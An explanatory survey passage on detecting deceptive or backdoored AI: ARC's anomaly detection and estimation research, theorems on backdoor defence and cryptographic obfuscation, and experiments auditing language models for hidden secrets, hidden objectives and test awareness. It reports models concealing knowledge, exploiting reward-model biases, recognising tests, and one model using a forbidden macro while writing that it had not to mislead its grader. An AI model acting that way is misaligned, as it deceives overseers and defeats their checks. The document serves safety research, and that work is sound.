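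In 2026 someone who had returned to ARC gave a more definite reply. ARC now aims to explain everything in a purely computational system, and to take only facts about real-world data as given. For example, it should be possible to calculate, more accurately than by playing out a number of games, how much losing a queen reduces a chess program's chances of winning. The explanation of a network with a trillion parameters would have roughly a trillion parameters, and the estimator would handle unimportant details by computing for longer. ARC prefers the facts it takes as given to be simple, such as "Obama" following "Barack", rather than facts like "this model always behaves nicely", which is about as complicated as the model.

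This is a better answer than ARC had in 2025, partly because it could fail in a way that people would notice. It still depends on safely learning facts about the data. In a 2026 overview, a researcher at ARC argues that we can learn these facts from samples because nature, unlike a trained network, was not optimized to look good to us. That argument is convincing for facts such as how often people ask a chatbot about homework. But in the comments on *returning to arc*, Christiano accepts that ARC will need learned hypotheses to describe the real world, and that these must generalize well. If such a hypothesis attributed the data to simulators who would one day introduce an error, even a perfect explanation of the network could depend on a false forecast of what it will encounter.

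### From anomalies to better estimates

During 2025 ARC turned to a goal it could measure. It wants to estimate a network's average output from its weights, at least as accurately as sampling would with the same amount of computation. Its matching sampling principle states that every network has an explanation, not much longer than its list of parameters, with which an estimator could achieve

(estimate − true average)² ≤ variance / N

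in about the time it takes to run the network N times. In ARC's full version this has to hold on average over many randomly chosen questions, because otherwise the explanation could simply state the answer.

The estimator must also work deductively. Suppose a network takes n bits as input, the available argument supports an estimate of 0 for its average output, and the network outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs tried. Sampling gives an estimate of 1, but ARC's estimator should give 100/2ⁿ, because nothing yet explains why the network would also output 1 on the other inputs. This makes the estimator suitable for checking a strategic predictor.

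ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from May 2026, reports success with untrained multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of network. The method calculates how an approximate distribution of inputs changes as it passes through each layer, without running the network on any input. For a fixed number of layers, its speed advantage over sampling grows in proportion to the network's width. With four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It also sometimes used no more arithmetic than N samples would need to estimate probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%. If N were 10,000, such a probability would be one in a million.

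These are ARC's strongest results on rare outputs so far, but they depend on the weights being random. Training builds structure into a network, including any malign reasoning, and the estimator would need more information to account for that structure. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* extends the approach to other random problems. ARC has also launched a public contest to improve its estimates for random networks. One entry, described in Pepper's *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (2026), handles 32 layers without sampling.

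The 2026 overview describes how ARC hopes to use such methods on a trained model. Developers would watch the training process, record each piece of structure as it appeared, use the record to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and train the model to reduce that chance. They would need to watch training because cryptography could in principle make a finished network's structure impossible to recover. Mechanistic anomaly detection is now an optional part of this plan and "mostly on the back burner". According to the overview, nobody has turned the idea into a precise conjecture, and its author doubts that anyone at ARC could spell out how it would work.

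Christiano thinks it very likely that everything a computation does has a good explanation, but he thinks finding one for a neural network is more likely than not to be much harder than training the network. In *returning to arc*, he puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. He also thinks that if ARC is going to fail, it has a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. ARC could not yet fully explain even the tiny trained networks in its AlgZoo collection.

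If the plan works, Christiano expects developers to be able to estimate the probability that investigating an incident would reveal something horribly wrong. The estimate should rise sharply when a model starts trying to take over, unless the model could hide the attempt from the investigators too. He thinks developers would eventually have to refer to the causes of what they observe, which was the purpose of mechanistic anomaly detection in 2022.

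## What can be proved about detecting a planted deviation

Mechanistic anomaly detection is still too vaguely defined for theorems, but researchers have proved theorems about a simpler problem. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies functions with a backdoor. An attacker changes the function's answer on one input, the trigger, and leaves the function almost unchanged elsewhere. Recognizing the trigger when it arrives is a formal stand-in for catching the vault's predictor on the night it gives a false answer about the service door.

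### The rules of the game

Each function takes a string of n bits, such as a description of a plan, and outputs 0 or 1, such as whether the forecast shows a diamond. Both players know the class F of allowed functions. The game has four steps:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a probability distribution D over inputs and an original function f from F.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from D.
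3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input or f* with the trigger. The defender can read the function's full description and draw more examples from D, then must accept or reject.

The defender never sees the two functions together and can win half the time by guessing. If the attacker has no legal f*, the defender wins whenever the coin flip would have selected f*.

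The defender has a chance because the attacker cannot choose the trigger and must choose f before learning it. An attacker who could choose the trigger would take two functions that differ on one rare input and call either of them the original. Knowing the trigger before choosing f could also be enough. Suppose every function in F shows an empty pedestal for exactly one plan. The attacker could start with the function that singles out the trigger, then switch to one that singles out some other plan at random. Whether or not the switch was made, the defender would receive a function that singles out a random plan other than the one in question, and so could not tell the two cases apart.

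The defender judges one input at a time because examining the function alone may not reveal a backdoor. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* cites a 2022 result by Goldwasser, Kim and co-authors, who showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient examination of the finished model will reveal. They also found that averaging the model's answers over small random changes to an input can still neutralize the backdoor if the model is smooth enough.

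### How rare a deviation has to be

For a defender with unlimited computing power, the outcome depends almost entirely on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of F, which measures how flexible the class is. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of assigning 0s and 1s to them, some function in the class outputs exactly those values. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set the class shatters.

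Suppose there are ten plans for the vault, lasting one hour, two hours and so on up to ten. If F contains only rules of the form "the diamond is safe if the plan takes at most t hours", with t from 0 to 10, any single plan is safe under some rules and unsafe under others. But no rule makes a shorter plan unsafe and a longer one safe, so d = 1. If F contains all 1,024 ways of labelling the ten plans, d = 10.

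Christiano and colleagues prove that the best win probability a defender can guarantee is at least 1 − 15dε and at most 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, except that it never drops below one half. The defender therefore wins almost every time if ε is small compared with 1/d. For the class with d = 10, the limits are:

| Largest allowed disagreement, ε | Some defender guarantees at least | No defender guarantees more than |
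|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 50% |
| 1% | 50% | 95.5% |
| 0.1% | 85% | 99.55% |
| 0.01% | 98.5% | 99.955% |

The 95.5% comes from an attacker who makes one plan come up 91% of the time and each of the other nine 1% of the time. The attacker labels the nine rare plans by tossing coins. If the trigger is one of them, the attacker flips its label. Flipping one label in a random list leaves the list random, so the defender can only guess. If the trigger is the common plan, flipping its label would change 91% of the answers, which the rules forbid, so the defender wins by accepting. The defender's overall chance of winning is 0.91 + 0.09 × 0.5 = 0.955.

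The same attack mostly fails against the rules with a cutoff. If the original rule has a cutoff of six hours, no other rule in F differs from it only on the three-hour plan. The attacker can flip the rule's output on a single plan only if the trigger is the six-hour or the seven-hour plan.

The defender relearns the function several times and takes a vote. With ε = 0.01%, the defender draws 2,000 random examples from the function it was given and uses them to predict that function's answer on the suspect input. There is at most a 20% chance that the sample includes a point where f and f* disagree. Otherwise the examples are the same as the original function would have produced, and for d = 10 the prediction is wrong at most about 0.5% of the time on average. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and rejects the input if most of the predictions differ from the function's answer. Repetition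 makes the 20% risk negligible, and the remaining errors add up to at most 1.5%.

For a neural network, d is similar to the number of parameters. A 99% guarantee for a network with a trillion parameters requires ε below about 7 × 10⁻¹⁶. The Alignment Research Center considers it reasonable to assume that a deceptive model deviates far less often than 1/d. The number of training examples grows roughly in line with the number of parameters, so a model that deviated more often would do so repeatedly in training, and training would remove the behaviour. This argument is rough, because a deviation that occurs once in ten trillion inputs would probably not appear in a trillion training examples, yet would be too common for the theorem to guarantee better than guessing.

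### Defenders with limited time

The relearning method in the proof takes exponential time. A practical defender needs a method that runs in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of n and of 1/δ, where δ is the acceptable chance of losing. The attacker's ε must also be below a threshold of the same polynomial kind.

Every efficiently PAC learnable class of functions has an efficient defence. A class is efficiently PAC learnable ("probably approximately correct") if a polynomial-time algorithm can take random examples of any function in it, drawn from any distribution, and with high probability produce a program that is nearly always right. Christiano and colleagues construct the defence by using this algorithm as the learner in the voting method.

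The converse is false, at least in an idealized setting where programs can consult a shared random function. In that setting, a class of 2^n random-looking functions is too hard to learn, but any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no legal f* and the defender can accept everything. Adding a single exception to each function ensures that the attacker always has a legal move, but the exception is then visible in the function's description, and the defender only has to look for it. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that a similar class exists in ordinary computation.

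Decision trees are a less contrived example. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time and follows a branch until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender can reject whenever the input's leaf is too deep. Suppose trees have at most 1,000 leaves, the defender accepts a 1% chance of error, and ε is below one in ten billion. A random input reaches a given leaf at depth k with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so the chance that it reaches a leaf deeper than 16 in the original tree is less than 1%, and the defender can use 16 as the cutoff. The trigger reaches one leaf in the original tree and one in the backdoored tree. The two trees disagree on every input that reaches both of these leaves, and if the leaves' depths add up to d, such inputs make up at least 2⁻ᵈ of all inputs. That fraction must be below one in ten billion, so d is at least 34. If the trigger's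 leaf is no deeper than 16 in the original tree, its leaf in the backdoored tree is at least 18 deep, and the defender rejects.

This takes about as long as running the tree once, whereas a learner would have to look at many examples. Unlike a learner, the defender checks how the function arrived at its answer, as mechanistic anomaly detection is supposed to do. But the check may not extend easily to richer classes. For formulas built from logic gates, a defender might look for gates that receive an improbable combination of inputs. Thomas Read found a backdoored formula in which every gate's inputs look ordinary even on the trigger. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes the anomaly, so a defender might need to know how to rewrite it.

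### The limit for general circuits

The negative result concerns Boolean circuits of polynomial size, which can express roughly what neural networks can. It makes the cryptographic assumption that one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscators exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. An indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites a circuit so that it does the same thing but hides how. If two circuits behave identically, nobody can tell in polynomial time which of them an obfuscated version came from.

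Under these assumptions, Christiano and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time defender can do noticeably better than guessing, even if f and f* differ on a single input out of 2^n. A defender with unlimited time would have enough evidence to win almost every game, because the VC dimension of these circuits grows only polynomially and ε is exponentially small.

The theorem assumes only that some one-way function and some obfuscator exist, so breaking one particular cipher would not overturn it. A proof that P = NP would overturn it, because one-way functions could not then exist. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) still describes indistinguishability obfuscation as resting on well-founded assumptions, though far too inefficient for practical use. If the assumptions turned out to be false, this proof would no longer hold, but that alone would not provide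 a defence.

### Whether the theorems apply to a malign predictor

In the analogy, f is an honest predictor, f* a malign one, D the training data and x* the night of the service door. The random trigger is the weakest part of the analogy, because a malign hypothesis deviates when it reasons that deviating will benefit it, and relearning gives no protection against this. Hubinger's doubt about comparing networks from the same training process also applies, since ten predictors trained on the first one's forecasts might all vote for the same false forecast. The Alignment Research Center concedes that its voting defence seems to exploit this flaw in the analogy, and that other ways of favouring "normal" functions might also favour deceptive ones.

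Christiano and colleagues have somewhat more hope for a variant that picks a random function near the one in hand, giving more weight to closer ones, instead of learning the function again from scratch. It then checks whether the two functions agree on the suspect input. For suitable starting weights, its guarantee is nearly as good as that of voting, and it might even expose a deviation that was already in the original function. But if most of the nearby functions that carry any weight also give false answers about the service door, the check finds nothing.

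The negative result is unrealistic in a different way, because it assumes the attacker can write any code. Gradient descent is very unlikely to produce anything as exact as a cryptographic obfuscator. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* still treats obfuscation as a real concern, because researchers struggle to work out what ordinary trained networks are doing.

Backdoors that a model learns from corrupted training data are a case in between. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that they lack this kind of protection, because a defender with labelled examples of inputs that do and do not trigger the backdoor can reconstruct the trigger condition. It treats getting those examples as a separate problem, which can be hard even with full access to the model. The owner of the vault faces this second problem, because a malign predictor that has never lied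 has provided no examples of when it would.

Unlike the defender in the game, the owner can watch training. In the proof for circuits, the attacker uses a secret key, and a defender who had the key could easily spot the trigger. A record of training might play the same role for a network, though nobody has yet shown that it would be enough. The Alignment Research Center suggests studying versions of the game in which the defender sees the attacker's computation, or in which the attacker can choose the trigger but has limited computing power.

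### The no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) bases its confidence that networks contain structure a defender could use partly on a conjecture it formulated in 2023 and published in February 2025. *A computational no-coincidence principle* starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics happens for a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, there ought to be an explanation, even if it fell short of a proof.

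The conjecture applies this to reversible circuits, which map 3n bits to 3n bits and never map two inputs to the same output. The "coincidence" is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved randomly, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. We would expect about 1,000 to do so, and the probability that none does would be about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits have the property anyway. For a circuit that flips every bit, the whole explanation is that it turns the final zeros into ones.

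According to the conjecture, there is a polynomial-time checking program that reads a circuit together with a hint, such that:

- for every circuit with the property, some hint of polynomial length makes the program accept;
- for 99% of random circuits, no hint does.

If the figure were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, roughly the claim that whenever a search has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none. Most complexity theorists reject that claim, as does ARC. The 99% version is weaker because the program only has to detect structure that could produce the property. For instance, a circuit that leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest would have the property about 37% of the time by chance, and the program could accept every circuit of this kind.

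For a defender, the property is like the claim that a predictor never produces a certain catastrophic output, and the hint is the explanation of why it never does. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, write that a proof of the conjecture would be evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure. A refutation would suggest that inscrutable circuits are common and that AI models contain them.

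Even if the conjecture is true, it guarantees only that a hint exists, and finding the hint could still take too long. The conjecture is therefore compatible with the negative result for circuits, because the hint for an obfuscated circuit could contain the attacker's key. For a trained network, the obvious place for a defender to look for the hint is again the record of training.

### Reasons for doubt

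Neyman, who wrote *A computational no-coincidence principle*, says that many theoretical computer scientists think its conjecture is false. One critic argued in the comments that most mathematical truths are arbitrary. For example, a simple program may halt after exactly 100 steps for no particular reason. The critic said mathematicians see reasons everywhere because they study the tidy cases. Hilton replied that the conjecture covers only coincidences too unlikely to occur by chance anywhere in the set of possibilities being considered. Ten bits can specify about 1,000 possibilities, so if each has a 1% chance of being true, roughly ten will be true, and none of them needs a reason. The conjecture's property of reversible circuits is so improbable that, on a naive count, no circuit should have it by chance.

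I think that answers the halting program example well, but it assumes that the naive count is reasonably reliable for circuits nobody would think to write down.

Experiments provide a little support. ARC generated small reversible circuits with the property, and in each case the reason was obvious from looking at the circuit. But large circuits have far more room for structure that nobody would recognize.

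The conjecture could also be true for an uninteresting reason, which ARC thinks is more likely than its being false for an uninteresting reason. An earlier version used the property of always outputting 1, which a checker could test by running the circuit on a few inputs and ignoring the hint. A version about counting triangles in networks of points was true but too simple to be informative. One reader noticed that random circuits made only of Toffoli gates, a standard reversible gate, always turn an input of all zeros into an output of all zeros. None of these circuits could have the property, so the conjecture would hold trivially. ARC's definition of a random circuit uses a wider range of gates.

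Another reader wanted ARC to show that the conjecture implies something about networks, and sketched a version for transformers that predict text well. Dunbar and Aaronson take a step in this direction. They show that wide networks with random weights have nearly independent outputs if the activation function, which each unit applies to its input, is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs. ReLU, a common choice, doesn't average zero unless it is shifted downwards. Networks with suitable activation functions could replace reversible circuits in the conjecture, but their weights are random, whereas the vault's predictor is trained.

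*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, under an extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself. A commenter on the post sees no clear reason to accept that assumption.

The conjecture still appears to be open in December 2026, but a different ARC conjecture has failed. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report on a stronger form of the matching sampling principle, in which the estimator would always beat random sampling instead of only equalling it. With N samples, the squared error of random sampling is proportional to 1/N, so its sum over all N grows without limit. The stronger conjecture was that some estimator always keeps this sum finite. ARC found estimators that do so for several kinds of problem, but an internal OpenAI model then found a counterexample to the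 general claim, which ARC verified in Lean, a proof-checking language.

The counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle itself, and Hilton and colleagues call it only a small negative update on their deeper conjectures. But it ruled out a possible formal substitute for "mechanistic", which still has no exact definition. The researchers regret spending about a person-year on a formal problem that AI had a good chance of solving soon. The no-coincidence conjecture is stated just as formally, so it may not stay open for long either.

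## What experiments on language models show

The backdoored functions in these theorems are theoretical, but researchers have also planted faults in real language models, so that they know what a reporter or detector should find. More recently, they have looked for concealment that nobody planted. How well the results apply to the SmartVault depends on how the failure arose. In some experiments, the model has a better answer than the one it gives, like a predictor with a dishonest reporter. In most, researchers trained the model to conceal something. Only a few involve models that acted strategically without such training, and these are the closest to a malign predictor and the hardest to check.

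### Models that know better than they answer

In 2022 Burns and colleagues tried to extract a language model's knowledge without labelling any statement as true or false. They searched its activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing text, for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite values. Truth has this property, and a method that needs no labels would avoid the central difficulty of ELK. But Farquhar and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that other features have it too. A character who agrees with a statement presumably disagrees with its negation, and in their experiments the method sometimes found a character's opinion instead of the model's knowledge. A human simulator would also pass this consistency check.

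Later testbeds kept the labels but let a method train only on the trustworthy part of the data. Roger and colleagues (2023) generated stories and questions about them. Each question has a true answer and a "measurement" from a fallible rule. A method trains on cases where the two agree, then must identify false measurements elsewhere. Mallen and colleagues introduced "quirky" models, which answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and make a particular kind of mistake when it mentions Bob. Each question has a difficulty rating, so a method can train on easy questions and be tested on hard ones.

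*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) used such models to test anomaly detectors. The detectors learned what a model's internal state normally looks like from easy questions that it answered as Alice, then scored hard questions by how far the state departed from normal. In the original data, a detector could do well by recognizing only the name Alice, so Johnston and colleagues used 16 names paired with correct answers and 16 paired with mistakes, with different names in training and testing. This made detection harder on most kinds of question.

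They measured success by the probability that a detector gives a random Bob case a higher score than a random Alice case. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. The table shows averages over the detectors they tried.

| Kind of question | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring a number | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

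Llama had learned to make Bob's mistakes about populations and sentiment, so there was something to detect. But the population questions had an unintended flaw in that the correct answer was "true" for every easy question and "false" for every hard one.

Averaged over all kinds of question, the best detector trained only on trusted cases scored about 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. If a detector's anomaly ratings for normal and anomalous plans follow bell curves of equal width, a vault owner who used a detector scoring 0.85 and wanted to catch 90% of the anomalies would also get alarms on about 43% of normal plans. Detectors that could also study unlabelled test cases did better, at 0.94 and 0.79. These detectors suit the low-stakes setting, where developers collect failures as they occur, but the owner of a single diamond has to catch the first failure.

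One result favours ARC's idea. On some questions Alice and Bob give the same answer, so only the cause of the answer differs. The detectors did about as well on these questions as on the rest, so they were not simply detecting wrong answers. But a name in the prompt determined the cause, and with a malign predictor the prompt would contain no such cue.

Using several detectors at once may not add much protection. Scores from activation-based detectors were almost perfectly correlated across tasks (0.97 and 0.99). Scores from detectors that estimated how much each part of the network affected the answer were less correlated (0.60), but simply combining the two kinds brought no improvement.

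A quirky model also differs from a malign predictor in what training rewarded. Giving Bob's wrong answers lowered the loss, so the model was correctly predicting a fallible character. It is therefore a fair stand-in for a reporter that has learned to repeat human errors, but a poor one for a hypothesis that forecasts accurately throughout training and deviates later.

### Secrets that researchers planted

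In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they have it. One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never states it. Another decodes and follows a hidden instruction in its prompt, such as to reply in three sentences, but doesn't admit to doing so. The third gives advice that suits a user of one gender but denies knowing the user's gender. A smaller model, acting as the auditor, then guesses the secret, either from a single exchange alone or with the help of a tool.

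The most effective tools relied on the model's written output rather than its activations. The researchers wrote the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is", and let it continue. They also had it write the user's side of the conversation, where its training in secrecy may not apply. With either method, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time on the hidden instruction and the user's gender, although a random guess at the gender would be right half the time. Tools that read activations also helped on these two secrets, but less. Nearly every tool failed on the secret word when the auditor asked for it directly.

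Cywiński and colleagues note that a model can refuse to reveal a secret without first computing it, in which case its activations don't contain the secret. ELK faces the same difficulty with the predictor that stops tracking the diamond to save computation. The first draft of their paper reported much better results from activations on the secret word. The models in that draft had trained on little besides their secrets, which biased their activations towards those secrets. The advantage disappeared when the researchers added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data. A method can therefore succeed at reading a planted secret because of how researchers planted it.

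*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes something closer to ELK's reporter. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. It starts as a copy of the model it reads and is then trained on about a million examples, in which it describes a model's instructions, answers yes-or-no questions about a text, or guesses the words just before or after the place the activations came from. Training takes little compute, as ELK requires. For a model with 70 billion parameters, it took the equivalent of 90 hours on one H200 chip.

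Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracle on the secret-keeping models, although it had never been trained on activations from a fine-tuned model. It named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that reads activations. On the hidden instruction, it scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best such tool. On two of the three secrets, it did at least as well as the best method that doesn't use the model's internals.

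People needed only the text to check the answers in the oracle's training data, so a reporter that predicted what a reader of the text would conclude could also have scored well in training. Such a reporter could not have named the secret word, because the text did not contain it. The result is therefore some evidence that training on checkable questions can teach a reporter to translate a model's latent knowledge. The experiment does not test the hard case in ELK, because everyone understands the word "gold" and the researchers already knew the answer.

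Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, dispensed with questions that have known answers. One copy of a model, the verbalizer, describes an activation in a few paragraphs. Another, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer when the reconstructor succeeds. The measure of success is

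1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean),

which is 0 for a reconstructor that always returns the mean and 1 for a perfect one. It started at 0.3–0.4, after preliminary training on summaries of text, and reached 0.6–0.8.

This is very close to the most popular winning idea in ARC's contest, a reporter that is rewarded for being useful to another AI. ARC objected that the reporter could hide the useful information in its choice of words, or in answers that people can't check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for information hidden in the wording by paraphrasing the descriptions, translating them into French and shuffling their points. The reconstructor did only slightly worse, so the exact wording mattered little.

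There is some trace of the other trick. The descriptions contain many false claims, such as that a text about Korean historical records cites a chronicle it never mentions. Deleting a false claim related to the text hurt the reconstruction more than deleting an unrelated one, so a false claim can give the reconstructor real information while misinforming a person. Nothing suggests that the verbalizer does this strategically, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. But in some early runs without the preliminary training, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstruction improved.

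The researchers then audited a model with a hidden objective, which Marks and colleagues had built in 2025 from Claude Haiku 3.5. The model had trained on documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. According to the study, all reward models share 52 biases, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal this. An auditor succeeds only by discovering that the model knows it is exploiting flaws in reward models, not just by noticing that it adds chocolate to recipes.

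In earlier work, auditors had needed access to the model's training data to succeed. Auditing agents that could read the verbalizer's descriptions sometimes succeeded without that access. Sparse autoencoders, an established tool that splits activations into recurring features, did not reliably help. They produced features for individual biases but none for the idea of exploiting a reward model.

The verbalizer did not work at every layer. Two-thirds of the way through the model, its descriptions mentioned specific biases but not the underlying objective. It also started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already held some information about the invented study before it read any activations. This helped in the experiment, but if a vault owner built a reporter by copying a malign predictor, the reporter might start with the predictor's goal.

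*AuditBench* (2026) extends this kind of audit to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. The auditing agents succeeded most often with tools that don't use the model's internals. With these tools, another model writes many varied prompts, and the auditor reads the audited model's replies.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They also examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge, and found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. This is a more natural case of latent knowledge than a planted secret, because the concealment was a side effect of training the model to forget. However, the comparison needs a clean earlier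 version of the model, and a predictor that developed a malign hypothesis during its original training would not have one.

### Strategic behaviour that nobody planted

A malign predictor would need to tell tests from real use, and current models have acquired some of this ability without anyone intending it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes an experiment in which Anthropic altered the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to weaken its awareness that it was in a test. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to roughly 8%, so the 0% rate had depended partly on the model recognizing the tests.

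Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for cases where Claude Opus 4.6 was aware of being tested but did not say so. They generated descriptions at 50 random points in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description referred to a test. They flagged two of 50 transcripts of internal coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing tests. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model itself never mentioned a test.

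Nobody can check these descriptions against what the model really believed, so the researchers changed things that ought to affect its suspicions, for instance by rewriting a chemistry exam question as a message from somebody puzzled by a lab result. The measure generally moved in the expected direction, although several of the shifts from rewriting were small enough to be noise. It is better for comparing situations than for estimating how suspicious a model is, because with 50 descriptions per transcript, an error in one description per thousand would flag about 5% of transcripts. The measure also missed cases in a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, where the model stated its suspicion openly but the random points mostly fell elsewhere.

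Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language, and the descriptions gave the researchers a lead they could check. The descriptions referred to that language long before the reply began, as if the model had inferred that it was the user's native language. The researchers then found faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with replies still in the original language.

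Another case looks more like deliberate concealment. During training, Claude Mythos Preview was told to complete a task without macros. It used one anyway and added a line to its program declaring that it had not. Its output gave no reason, but the descriptions referred to misleading the grader.

In a toy version of this problem, the researchers tested whether such a description captured a cause of the model's behaviour. Opus 4.6 always gives an odd number when a user asks for one. If its instructions mention that even numbers earn a reward, it almost always gives an even number and never mentions the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, had the reconstructor turn the edited text back into activations, and used the difference to adjust the model's state. Odd answers became more common. The behaviour is brittle, but this result is better evidence of a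 cause than a plausible description alone.

Both cases are examples of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its developers did not want. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking, and that probes (simple classifiers of activations) detect it in real time. Unlike a malign hypothesis, a model that deceives a grader for a higher score need not have any goal beyond the score.

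In the planted cases, the methods that only read what a model writes usually got the best results, but they may be losing their advantage. Lindsey (2026) warns in *Interpretability team priorities update* that models now do more of their thinking outside their written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand fully how networks work, which is roughly what ARC still wants. Over the past year, the team has moved towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 18 months, including tools that catch misalignment the model does not put into words.

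*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes a plan to train a model to oversee another model. It would learn from a large body of experiments on the other model, practise on oversight tasks with verified answers, and then answer questions such as whether the other model has an objective it would not admit to. The plan has no results yet. The trained model would also have to generalise from questions whose answers people can verify to questions whose answers they can't, which is the problem ELK describes.

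### Finding a real case of deception

Testing a deception detector requires examples that people can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack such examples. The danger comes from strategic deception, where a system chooses an action because of what it will make somebody believe. A stick insect misleads birds without choosing to. Similarly, a model trained to misbehave when it sees a trigger phrase may be acting by reflex rather than planning to deceive.

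Role-play raises a similar doubt. In one common test, the model plays a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents, who has to tell the president whether they are safe after an incident that nobody else knows about. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that all was well, but it also described its own rigid posture and racing pulse, as a novelist would, so it may have been writing fiction rather than trying to deceive anyone. A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise, so its false statements about itself were arguably sincere.

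Smith and colleagues considered several ways around these problems. Researchers could use a model's written reasoning to label its deceptions, but they would then count as honest any deception the reasoning doesn't reveal, and Lindsey expects that kind to become more common. They could train a model to hold a false belief, but would still have to find out whether the model really believed it. Smith and colleagues see more promise in secrets like the user's gender, which affect the model's advice even while it denies knowing them. They also accept that a detector trained on simple cases might work on strategic ones, but say that nobody could currently demonstrate this.

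A detector may also have nothing consistent to find. A chess program that searches through possible moves may often attack by moving one piece out of another's way, yet have no internal feature for that kind of attack, because it finds each one through a separate search. Similarly, if a predictor searches for the most useful forecast, a detector would need to find the search and its purpose.

None of the experiments described here tests a malign hypothesis inside a pure predictor, because the models in them answer questions, give advice or carry out tasks. In some, researchers planted the failure by rewarding it directly in training. In the others, the model was a general assistant that had already trained on much besides forecasting. Someone could train a video predictor to falsely show a diamond for one chosen plan, then try a reporter or an anomaly detector on it. This would usefully test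 whether these tools work on forecasts, but training would again have rewarded the failure directly. In a closer test, the predictor would forecast accurately because accuracy served some further goal, and would itself work out when to stop doing so. Researchers would then have to show that the goal had caused the false forecast, which is the kind of claim about a model's motives that Smith and colleagues find hard to establish.
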